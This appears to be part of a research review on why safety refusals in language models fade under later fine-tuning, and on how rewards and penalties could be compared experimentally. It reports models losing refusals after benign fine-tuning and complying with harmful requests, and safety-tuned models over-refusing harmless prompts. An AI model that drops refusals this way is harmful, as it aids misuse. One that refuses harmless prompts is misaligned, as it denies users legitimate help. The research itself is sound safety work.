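The proposed safeguard is to leave examples with large gradients out of fine-tuning. The evidence that these examples move a model back towards its pretrained state is weaker than the evidence that they do harm. Measured by KL divergence, both models were closer to their pretrained versions after training on these examples than after training on the median examples. But Llama was still much closer to its safety-trained version (0.14) than to its pretrained one (0.51).

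Bach and colleagues also compared each gradient with the direction from the safety-trained parameters back to the pretrained ones. In part of Qwen's last layer, the average similarity was 0.119 for long gradients and 0.104 for median ones. For Llama, the figures were 0.104 and 0.102, and neither model showed a difference in its middle layers. They also found that clipping long gradients to a maximum length didn't protect safety well enough, which is evidence against the explanation that long gradients simply move a model further in every direction. Every example was again a demonstration, so the experiment concerns gradient size, not the sign of the feedback.

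### What remains inside the model

A model that refuses less may no longer recognize harmful requests, or it may recognize them and answer anyway. To tell these two cases apart, Cao and colleagues used linear probes, which are weighted sums of a model's internal activations. They fitted the weights on each original model to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied the same weights to the fine-tuned versions.

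At the last token of the request, the probe still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 models, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful requests. The lowest score was 0.9987, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But at the last token before the answer, which belongs to the chat format, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original distance between harmful and harmless requests, while the others kept 87%. This distance shrank more in models whose compliance had risen more (rank correlation −0.87).

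For example, the original Llama-3.1-8B refused a request for instructions on robbing a bank. The request scored 1.02 just before the answer, on a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one 1. The score fell to 0.52 after training on Alpaca, and the model complied. After training on school mathematics, the score was 1.01 and the model still refused.

The probe shows that information about harm is present but doesn't establish that the model uses it, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. The separation was also less complete on requests from other sources, where the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request. Cao and colleagues add that pretrained models distinguish harmful requests before any safety training. What survived may therefore be knowledge from pretraining.

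Guo and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the refusal itself survives. Bringing unsafe answers back to 0% took only 10 safety examples after the runs with 100 harmless examples, and 50 after the runs with 5,000. Without any training, starting each answer with an apology reduced unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one with 256.

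This quick recovery resembles the way animals rapidly reacquire extinguished behaviour, but the comparison lacks a control. A model that had never learned to refuse might also learn to do so from 10 examples, and any chat model that starts a response with an apology is likely to continue with a refusal.

Researchers also disagree about where in the model the change happens. Guo and colleagues locate it in the last layer, partly because copying the original model's last-layer state into the fine-tuned model restored 97% of refusal words' lead over compliance words. But that state almost completely determines the first word of the answer, so copying it would have restored most of the lead even if the change began in an earlier layer. Cao and colleagues found that the change was visible by the middle layers in five of their eight models.

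### What DPO leaves in place

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined a related question, whether unwanted behaviour survives safety training. They used GPT-2 Medium, a small model that readily continues some prompts with insults. Training it with DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations lowered its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208.

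Before DPO, Lee and colleagues had identified vectors in the model's weights that promote toxic words when activated. DPO barely changed these vectors, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 before and after, but the model activated them less because small changes across the layers had shifted its internal state away from the region that triggers them. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the capability for toxic output rather than removing it.

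Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of the reduction these vectors explain. In GPT-2 Medium and three larger models, they kept the pre-DPO weights and set only the most toxic neurons to their average post-DPO activations. This reproduced 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved away from toxicity and the others moved towards it, leaving a modest net reduction.

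Yang and colleagues disagree with the earlier study about which neurons matter, but both found that DPO barely changes the weights. The stronger evidence of suppression is that the toxic vectors still promote toxic words when activated. The small change in weights is weaker evidence, because brief fine-tuning usually leaves weights nearly unchanged, whatever it does to behaviour.

The findings on DPO and on harmless fine-tuning both fit suppression better than erasure. DPO leaves the model able to produce toxic text, and harmless fine-tuning leaves it able to recognize harmful requests. In both cases, training seems mainly to change how the model uses its existing representations to answer. None of this depends on the sign of the feedback, since DPO rewarded the non-toxic text and penalized the toxic text with equal weight.

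### Safety data in pretraining

If later tuning only redirects what a model learned in pretraining, safety behaviour might last longer if the model learns it during pretraining. Maini, Goyal and colleagues tested this in *Safety Pretraining* (2025), using models with 1.7 billion parameters. They rewrote unsafe web text to explain its risks, turned the worst of it into conversations in which an assistant refuses, and added moral lessons in the style of educational web pages. In another version, they also inserted a special warning tag into harmful passages.

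All the models then had instruction tuning that included refusals, after which almost none of the harmful requests succeeded. The differences appeared only after further training on school mathematics:

| Pretraining data | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
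| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags | About 8% |

As in the earlier toy example, models with similar refusal rates differed greatly in durability. Removing unsafe text altogether gave worse results. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the model never having learned how to respond to such material. When they introduced the warning tags only during instruction tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded. But the pretraining versions also used far more safety data, including about 100 billion tokens of rewritten text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of the amount of data.

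Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, separated the two. They took a partly pretrained model, OLMo-2-1B, and gave it a last 500 million tokens of either web text or safety text. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. Identical instruction tuning followed, after which the two versions refused about equally often. Lu and colleagues then trained both for helpfulness with DPO, or for arithmetic with reinforcement learning, and measured the fall in refusals in percentage points:

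| Later training | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| DPO for helpfulness | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |

In a further test, two versions of the model were trained on the same safety text and the same web text, but in opposite orders. On three benchmarks, DPO lowered refusals by 3, 25 and 35 points when the safety text came last, and by 13, 44 and 51 points when it came first. The elasticity theory can't explain this difference because it ignores order.

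Training on 500 million tokens of safety text gave less protection the more pretraining came before it, falling from 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens to 3.0 after 504 billion and 0.5 after 4 trillion. These figures come from a slightly different set of prompts than the table. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens, so they would probably need much more safety text for the same effect. The protected model also refused more harmless requests. Lu and colleagues found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two versions' answers were, so the lasting effect was a general tendency to refuse.

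Pretraining has no penalties and raises the probability of every token in the text, including the unsafe drafts and the tagged harmful passages. A model can therefore learn from bad examples without negative feedback, as long as the surrounding text marks them as bad. These experiments show that imitation alone can make refusals more durable, but they don't show whether penalties would have worked better.

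### Preference data that lowers refusals

The DPO results from Lu and colleagues also show that ordinary preference training can cause the loss of refusals. Their UltraFeedback pairs were meant to improve helpfulness, and the loss was a side effect. This differs from likelihood displacement, where refusals fall even though the pairs are meant to increase them.

Sometimes the preference data directly favours compliance. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in Dolci, a widely used public dataset. They compared a model's internal feature activations on chosen and rejected responses, and used the differences to predict how DPO would change the model. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how groups of features changed after training.

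Some preference pairs in Dolci teach a model to comply with unsafe requests, and Llama-3.1-8B had a lower safety score after DPO on Dolci than before. In one example, the model refused and redirected the user before DPO, but afterwards it largely followed the request and added disclaimers. When the chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses, the reward and the penalty both push the model towards compliance, so the result can't show which of them lowered the safety score more.

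### The missing comparison of rewards and penalties

Two searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study comparing how long the same safety behaviour lasts when trained by reward alone and by penalty alone. The nearest work is theoretical. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that penalties alone are enough, because errors can be listed while good responses depend on context. It relies partly on Zhu and colleagues' finding that a model can improve at mathematics by training only on its failures.

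That argument covers only how a model acquires a behaviour, and how long the behaviour lasts is a separate question. It is also less convincing for refusals than for mathematics, because when a penalty makes one compliant answer less likely, the other answers likely to come from a model that has not yet learned to refuse may be mostly compliant too.

Comparisons of whole training methods can't isolate the effect of penalties on how long refusals last. If one model learns to refuse from demonstrations and another learns through DPO, with the same refusals as chosen responses, the methods differ in more than DPO's penalties. DPO also adds a second set of responses, regularization toward the reference model, and a gradient weight that shrinks as the margin between chosen and rejected responses grows. The two models would probably also have different log-odds of refusing before any further training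 began. KTO weights its samples by a different rule, and PPO trains on responses that the model writes itself.

These other differences can affect safety scores even when two methods both reward some responses and penalize others. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) tested supervised tuning and several preference methods. On one dataset unlike the training data, DPO scored 0.905 for safety and KTO scored 0.785.

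Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, found that supervised training on refusals and supervised training on reasoning that justifies the safety decision had different effects, although both use only positive feedback. Training on reasoning produced a distinct internal computation of refusal in all three models they studied. Their third method, ORPO, trains the model to imitate the chosen response and penalises the rejected one, so it differs from the other two in its objective as well as in its use of negative feedback.

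How long safety training lasts may also depend on which refusals are trained. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) argues that safety training with DPO often reinforces refusals that the model would rarely write by itself, which leaves refusal as a narrow exception to its usual behaviour. Its method selects safe responses that are closer to the model's natural output. If such refusals last longer, a comparison of rewards and penalties would also have to use refusals that were equally likely before training.

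The Llama model that Guo and colleagues trained on 10,000 examples learned from written refusals alone in that stage of training. No matching model has learned the same refusals from penalties, so half of the comparison is still missing.

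## How the asymmetry could be measured

In earlier comparisons of rewards and penalties, the rewarded and penalized samples usually also differed in length, probability or number. The design proposed here is meant to separate these influences. Most of its parts come from published methods, but nobody has run it as a whole. It starts from an open chat model that refuses some harmful requests and answers others, so that training can move its refusal rate in either direction.

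### Step 1: flip the label

The laboratory saves one checkpoint and makes two copies. Both copies train on the same response to the same prompt, but one treats it as rewarded and the other as penalized. Wang and colleagues, who devised endpoint probing, write the two losses as

$$L^+ = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad L^- = +\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) .$$

Both losses are linear in log-probability and one is −1 times the other, so their gradients are equal in size and opposite in direction. In the formula for logit changes in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), reversing the sign of the advantage likewise reverses every change without altering its size. If the reward and the penalty still have effects of different sizes, the cause must be the step size, repeated steps, clipping, saturation of the loss or the optimizer.

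An index puts the comparison on a scale from −1 to 1:

$$I = \frac{|\text{fall}| - |\text{rise}|}{|\text{fall}| + |\text{rise}|} .$$

The measure is 0 when the two effects are equal, and it is positive when the penalty's effect is larger. Palminteri and colleagues used the same form to compare a person's two learning rates, but put the positive rate first.

In the earlier three-token example, a token with probability 0.1 received one large step in each direction. The result depends on the scale:

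| Scale | Rise | Fall | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 1.18 | 1.43 | 0.10 |
| Percentage points | 22.5 | 7.6 | −0.49 |
| Log-odds | 1.47 | 1.51 | 0.01 |

The same reward and penalty steps can show a slightly stronger effect from the penalty, a much stronger effect from the reward, or almost no difference, depending on the scale. Log-odds seem the best scale for the main index because they cancel most of the softmax's curvature. For a long response, they have to be calculated token by token, because the probability of the whole response is so small that its log-odds and log-probability are nearly equal.

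An index of 0.10 in log-probability is therefore no evidence that penalties are stronger. Researchers can check this by shrinking the step. With a step a tenth as large, the index in this example drops from 0.096 to 0.009. If the index doesn't shrink towards zero in the real model, something in the setup is probably wrong.

Inherited optimizer state is a likely cause. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients, typically weighting the old average at 90% and the new gradient at 10%. Suppose that average is +1 for some parameter at the checkpoint, and the new gradient is +1 in one copy and −1 in the other. The averages become +1.0 and +0.8, so both copies move the parameter in the same direction. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) reset Adam's averages before fine-tuning in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, and the laboratory should do the same. It should also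 switch off weight decay, which shrinks the parameters of both copies alike. After one step, the average of the two copies' parameters should equal the checkpoint's, apart from rounding error.

Repeated steps are a different matter, because the two copies no longer have the same gradient once they have moved apart. Take a model with only two possible tokens and train on one of them, which starts at probability 0.1, in many very small steps:

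| Sum of the learning rates | Rise in log-probability | Fall in log-probability | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.82 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 2.24 | 19.78 | 0.80 |

By the last row, the reward can barely raise the response's probability further, but the penalty can still lower it. Measuring in log-odds doesn't remove this difference, since the index is still 0.60. The asymmetry is real, but it comes from training on the same response repeatedly. Sampling fresh responses from each copy before every step would show how much of it remains on-policy.

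A high index can also result from training that has broken the model. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) describes what happens when an unlearning method only penalizes fixed texts. The loss on text the model was supposed to remember exploded within tens of steps, and the model ended up producing noise. The laboratory should therefore track the log-probability of unrelated text and end the comparison once it has dropped by a preset amount.

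### Step 2: match the samples and record every level

Safety training rewards refusals and penalizes compliance, so the sign of the feedback normally changes with the content of the response. Four training runs would separate the effects of sign and content: one rewards refusals, one penalizes refusals, one rewards compliant answers, and one penalizes compliant answers. Developers care most about rewarding refusals and penalizing compliant answers, which both aim to increase refusals. The other two runs would show how much of any difference between these methods is due to content.

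All the responses should be sampled in the same way from the starting checkpoint. If a refusal has 40 tokens and a compliant answer has 400, the laboratory can train on the first 40 tokens of each.

The sets of responses given positive and negative feedback should contain similar numbers of tokens in each range of probability, because responses with the same total probability can produce gradients of different sizes. For example, a response of two tokens with probability 0.1 each has the same total probability, 0.01, as one whose tokens have probabilities 0.01 and 1. The gradient on each token's own logit has size 1 minus the token's probability, and these sizes add up to 1.8 for the first response and 0.99 for the second.

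A comparison of reward-only and penalty-only training also needs to control for the number of samples. Zhu and colleagues used 8,192 answers per batch. At a success rate of 75%, the reward-only run would get 6,144 samples from each batch and the penalty-only run would get 2,048. Drawing the same number for both removes this difference.

Comparing positive and negative feedback also requires an equal number of distinct texts on each side. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) tried to test whether safety declines because of the direction of fine-tuning, towards answering or towards refusing. Its answering run had 1,000 distinct target texts, while its refusing runs had 1 and 154, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of direction. The paper suggests generating a varied refusal for every prompt.

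With matched samples, the laboratory can record all five quantities:

| Quantity | What to record | Misleading result | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample weight | The weight applied to each token | Equal weights in the formula become unequal after clipping or averaging over length | Log the weights during training |
| Gradient size | Length of each sample's gradient | Long gradients cancel across samples | Also measure the length of the average gradient |
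| Log-probability | Trained responses and a fixed set of other responses | A penalized answer falls and another harmful answer rises | Include other refusals, other compliant answers and unrelated text |
| Behaviour on new prompts | Refusals of harmful and of harmless requests | The model refuses everything, or writes nonsense | Score the two kinds of request separately and count nonsense on its own |
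| Durability | Steps until half the gain is gone | The runs start further training with different log-odds | Match log-odds as well as refusal rates |

Tracking other responses matters because Razin and colleagues saw refusal rates collapse while the training loss steadily improved. A CHES score can flag preference pairs that may cause this, and endpoint probing can show whether rewards or penalties move the model towards its final behaviour.

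The prompt also affects where the probability goes, because of the squeezing effect that Ren analyses. Penalizing a rare compliant answer should therefore strengthen refusal on prompts that the checkpoint would usually refuse, but may only strengthen the usual answer on prompts that it would usually answer. These opposite effects could cancel out in an average over both kinds of prompt, so the laboratory should report results for each kind separately.

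### Step 3: vary the dose

Tang and colleagues scaled only the positive or only the negative advantages by factors from 0.2 to 5. The same factors would also work for safety training that uses both positive and negative feedback.

Varying the weight on the samples would not work for reward-only or penalty-only training under Adam. Adam largely ignores the overall scale of the gradient, so doubling every penalty would hardly change the step. The resulting flat curve would make it look as if penalties had no dose-response relationship. Experiments could instead vary the number of samples, or add a fixed loss on ordinary helpful conversations to every run, so that the weight on the safety samples changes their influence relative to that loss. *Safety Offset Learning* suggests a similar mixture for its refusing runs, because a model that refuses everything "satisfies every safety metric we report"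 without telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

For each dose, the laboratory measures how often the model refuses harmful and harmless requests, using prompts that were not in training. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) plots both rates at successive checkpoints, which is better than measuring only at the end. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* found that safety fine-tuning brought Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B to a success rate above 90% against harmful prompts but also made models reject more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful. In the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the tendency to refuse harmless prompts appeared early in training.

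Suppose the reward-only run ends up refusing 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, while the penalty-only run refuses 99% and 40%. The reward-only run distinguishes the two kinds of request better, because the gap between them in log-odds of refusal is 5.9, compared with 5.0 for the penalty-only run. The penalty-only run would look safer if we counted only harmful requests.

The most useful graph would plot refusals of harmless requests against refusals of harmful ones, with one point for each checkpoint of each run. If all the runs follow the same curve, the sign of the feedback affects only how fast a model moves along it, and changing the amount of feedback could make up the difference. If reward-only and penalty-only runs follow different curves, no amount of one kind of feedback can reproduce the results of the other.

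Small gaps between the curves may be noise, especially on the vertical axis. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with two random seeds for each of three recipes. Within a recipe, the two seeds differed by up to 2.3 percentage points in the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests, and by up to 8 points in the rate of refusals on XSTest, a test of over-refusal.

### Step 4: fit two learning rates

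The two-rate model needs a series of actions with known outcomes. A laboratory could produce one by training a model on borderline requests that it sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, in small batches, with rewards and penalties assigned at random. Psychologists have to infer values from choices, but here researchers can read the log-odds of refusing, $\ell$, at every checkpoint. The model to fit is

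$$\Delta \ell = \sum_i s_i\, \alpha^{\pm}\, \delta_i ,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the advantage of sample $i$ and $s_i$ is +1 for a refusal and −1 for an answer. The rate is $\alpha^+$ if the advantage is positive and $\alpha^-$ if it is negative.

Fitting this model could produce a large apparent asymmetry where none exists. If the language model refuses 90% of the time, a rewarded refusal changes the log-odds in proportion to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and a penalized answer changes them in proportion to 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If training only rewards refusals and only penalizes answers, the fitted $\alpha^-$ will be nine times $\alpha^+$, although the training rule treats both signs alike. Random labels prevent this, because each behaviour then gets both kinds of feedback. The laboratory should also fit a rival model with a single rate multiplied by 1 minus the probability of the sampled behaviour.

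Another rival is a habit of repeating. Its counterpart in training is any term that reinforces whatever the model has just produced, such as the lowered baseline that adds a constant to every advantage. With advantages of only one size, nobody could distinguish this from unequal rates:

| Advantage | Equal rates of 0.3 and a habit of 0.1 | Rates of 0.4 and 0.2, no habit |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
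| −1 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.20 |
| −0.5 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

The last two rows separate the explanations, so the experiment needs rewards and penalties of at least two sizes.

Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, confirmed that a habit can be mistaken for unequal learning rates and showed that the reverse also happens. When they simulated learners with unequal rates and no habit, estimates from a model that allowed only for habit wrongly showed one. A hybrid model that included both features gave the correct result in each case.

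Sugawara and Katahira then fitted the hybrid model to the choices of 143 people. The apparent tendency to learn more from good news than from bad disappeared when the model let several earlier choices influence the next one, but not when it included only the latest choice. The earlier test by Palminteri and colleagues included only the latest choice. Sugawara and Katahira also reanalysed two published datasets that had shown an asymmetry, and found that it remained in one of them. A habit term for a language model should likewise include several earlier batches.

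In *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (2019), Wilson and Collins recommend checking that a fitting procedure recovers known learning rates from simulated data before trusting the rates it produces from real data. In their example, simulated learners made 1,000 choices between machines that paid 20% and 80% of the time. The fit generally recovered the learning rate well, but was less accurate when the inverse temperature was below 1 or above 10. They add that recovery from simulated data is the best case, since real behaviour never comes exactly from the fitted model.

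Ni and colleagues simulated 30 datasets for each combination of five starting expectations and seven pairs of learning rates, 1,050 in all, and a laboratory could use this range as a template. It can avoid much of the false asymmetry that a wrong starting expectation creates by logging the advantages used in training instead of reconstructing them from an assumed expectation. Its simulations should still vary the starting preference for refusing, and should include learners with equal rates to measure how often model comparison wrongly favors the two-rate model.

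The rival models must also allow an asymmetry in either direction. Colas and colleagues fitted one set of models in which either learning rate could be higher and another in which the negative rate could never exceed the positive one. The second set can't detect a stronger effect from penalties than from rewards.

The label-flip test provides an independent check on the fitted $\alpha^-$ and $\alpha^+$. An index of 0.10 means that the fall is 1.2 times as large as the rise. If the fitted $\alpha^-$ is nine times $\alpha^+$ in the same model at a similar step size, the fit probably reflects something other than the sign of the feedback.

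### Step 5: time the loss of refusals

One group of models learns to refuse from rewards alone and another from penalties alone. Training stops when each model reaches the same refusal rate on new harmful requests, say 90%, and the same average log-odds of refusing. The laboratory should confirm the match on a second set of prompts, because a checkpoint chosen for its score on the first set may have reached that score by chance. Both groups then get identical further training, with the same examples in the same order.

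*ForgetBench* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how long edited facts survive later edits. It defines the half-life as the first point at which accuracy falls to half its initial level. For refusals, half of the gain from safety training is a better threshold. If a model refused 40% of harmful requests before safety training and 90% afterwards, it has lost half the gain when its refusal rate falls to 65%. Half of the 90% would be 45%, by which point the model has lost nine-tenths of the gain.

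The crossing usually falls between two checkpoints, so Gu and colleagues interpolate. With refusal rates $R_{k-1}$ and $R_k$ on either side of the threshold $\theta$, at steps $t_{k-1}$ and $t_k$, the half-life is

$$t_{1/2} = t_{k-1} + \frac{R_{k-1} - \theta}{R_{k-1} - R_k}\,(t_k - t_{k-1}) .$$

A model that refuses 70% at step 40 and 60% at step 80 has a half-life of 60 steps. If a model does not reach the threshold during the run, the laboratory should record its half-life as longer than the run. Leaving such models out would make the more durable group look less durable than it is.

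*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) has already used this kind of design to study mathematical reasoning. Sheikh trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the model's own correct solutions, for the same number of updates. One copy saw 579 solutions about eight times each, and another 4,480 solutions once each. Both then solved about 95% of new problems. After one epoch of training on everyday instructions, the copy trained on repeated solutions had lost 9.6 percentage points more accuracy than the other. A third copy, which saw the same 579 problems but with a new solution each time, lost no accuracy.

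All of Sheikh's copies learned from positive examples, so repetition alone can change how long a learned behavior lasts. If the reward-only group is trained on a few refusals many times and the penalty-only group is trained on many compliant answers once each, the refusals may fade faster because of the repetition.

Sheikh also found a confound in LoRA, which trains added parameters called an adapter. Repetition had made the adapter's parameters larger, and later updates to it moved the model's weights 1.6 times as far. When Sheikh merged the adapter into the model and trained a new one, the extra loss after one epoch shrank from 9.6 points to 0.2. Even with a new adapter, the model trained on repeated solutions still lost 9.4 points more under harsher training. The laboratory should merge both groups' adapters before further training and measure how far each model's weights move.

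A short half-life shows that the behaviour has gone, but not that the model has lost the representations behind it. Luo and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the other rules in their output, but their internal representations of those rules stayed nearly intact until training had continued for orders of magnitude longer. The time until the behaviour disappeared was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time until the representations decayed was inversely proportional to its square. Halving the learning rate would therefore double the first time and quadruple the second, so half-lives from runs with different learning rates aren't comparable.

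Relearning time helps distinguish suppression from erasure. After one of the harsher stages, Sheikh gave the model trained on repeated solutions five updates of reasoning training, which closed 98% of its gap to the model that had seen each solution once. For refusals, the laboratory would count how many safety examples restore the original rate, and compare this with the count for a model that refuses equally rarely but never had the safety training. The recovery experiment by Guo and colleagues lacked this control.

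A fixed linear probe for harmful requests would add evidence about the model's representations. Cao and colleagues cite a study in which a probe still ranked requests mostly correctly after harmful fine-tuning, although its cut-off between harmful and harmless no longer worked. Low accuracy at the old cut-off could therefore wrongly suggest that a model had lost the information.

### Count training runs, not prompts

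A comparison of rewards and penalties as training methods has to use the training run as the unit of replication, even when the benchmark has hundreds of prompts. Those prompts all test the same trained model, and another run of the same recipe would have produced a different model.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned each of their models five times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed. They tested the results on 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, one seed gave a model that complied with 73% of the requests and another gave one that complied with 82%. If we treat the 440 prompts as independent observations, the standard error of this difference is

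$$\sqrt{\frac{0.73 \times 0.27}{440} + \frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{440}} \approx 0.028 .$$

The difference is 3.2 standard errors, which would occur by chance about once in 750 comparisons. A researcher who had trained one of these models with rewards and the other with penalties would have announced a clear effect of the sign. (This is the largest gap among several settings, so most pairs of seeds would differ by less.)

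Suppose that refusal rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and that a test with 440 prompts adds an independent error of 2 points. The standard error of the difference between reward-only and penalty-only training is then:

| Runs per group | Prompts | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 4,400 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 440 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 440 | 2.0 |

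Using five times as many runs cuts the error by more than half, whereas using ten times as many prompts barely reduces it. The laboratory would need about 13 runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. Using the same seeds in both groups and comparing the runs in pairs might reduce that number.

Sampling and judging also add noise. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that 5% to 12% of prompts switched between refusal and compliance across seeds even at a temperature of 0, where a model always picks its most likely token. At a temperature of 1, the share was 12% to 24%. Some switches came from the judge model rather than the model being tested. Scoring each prompt several times reduces this noise but not the differences between training runs.

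Durability probably varies even more. Sheikh's confidence intervals account for variation in the choice of test problems but not between training runs, so Sheikh repeated the experiment. In one of the harsher stages, the extra loss from repeated solutions ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points across runs. The effect had the same direction in every run, but a single run would have given a poor estimate of its size.

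Repeating experiments on this scale is affordable. Sheikh's original experiments, mostly on a 9-billion-parameter model, used computing worth about \$2,437 at list prices.
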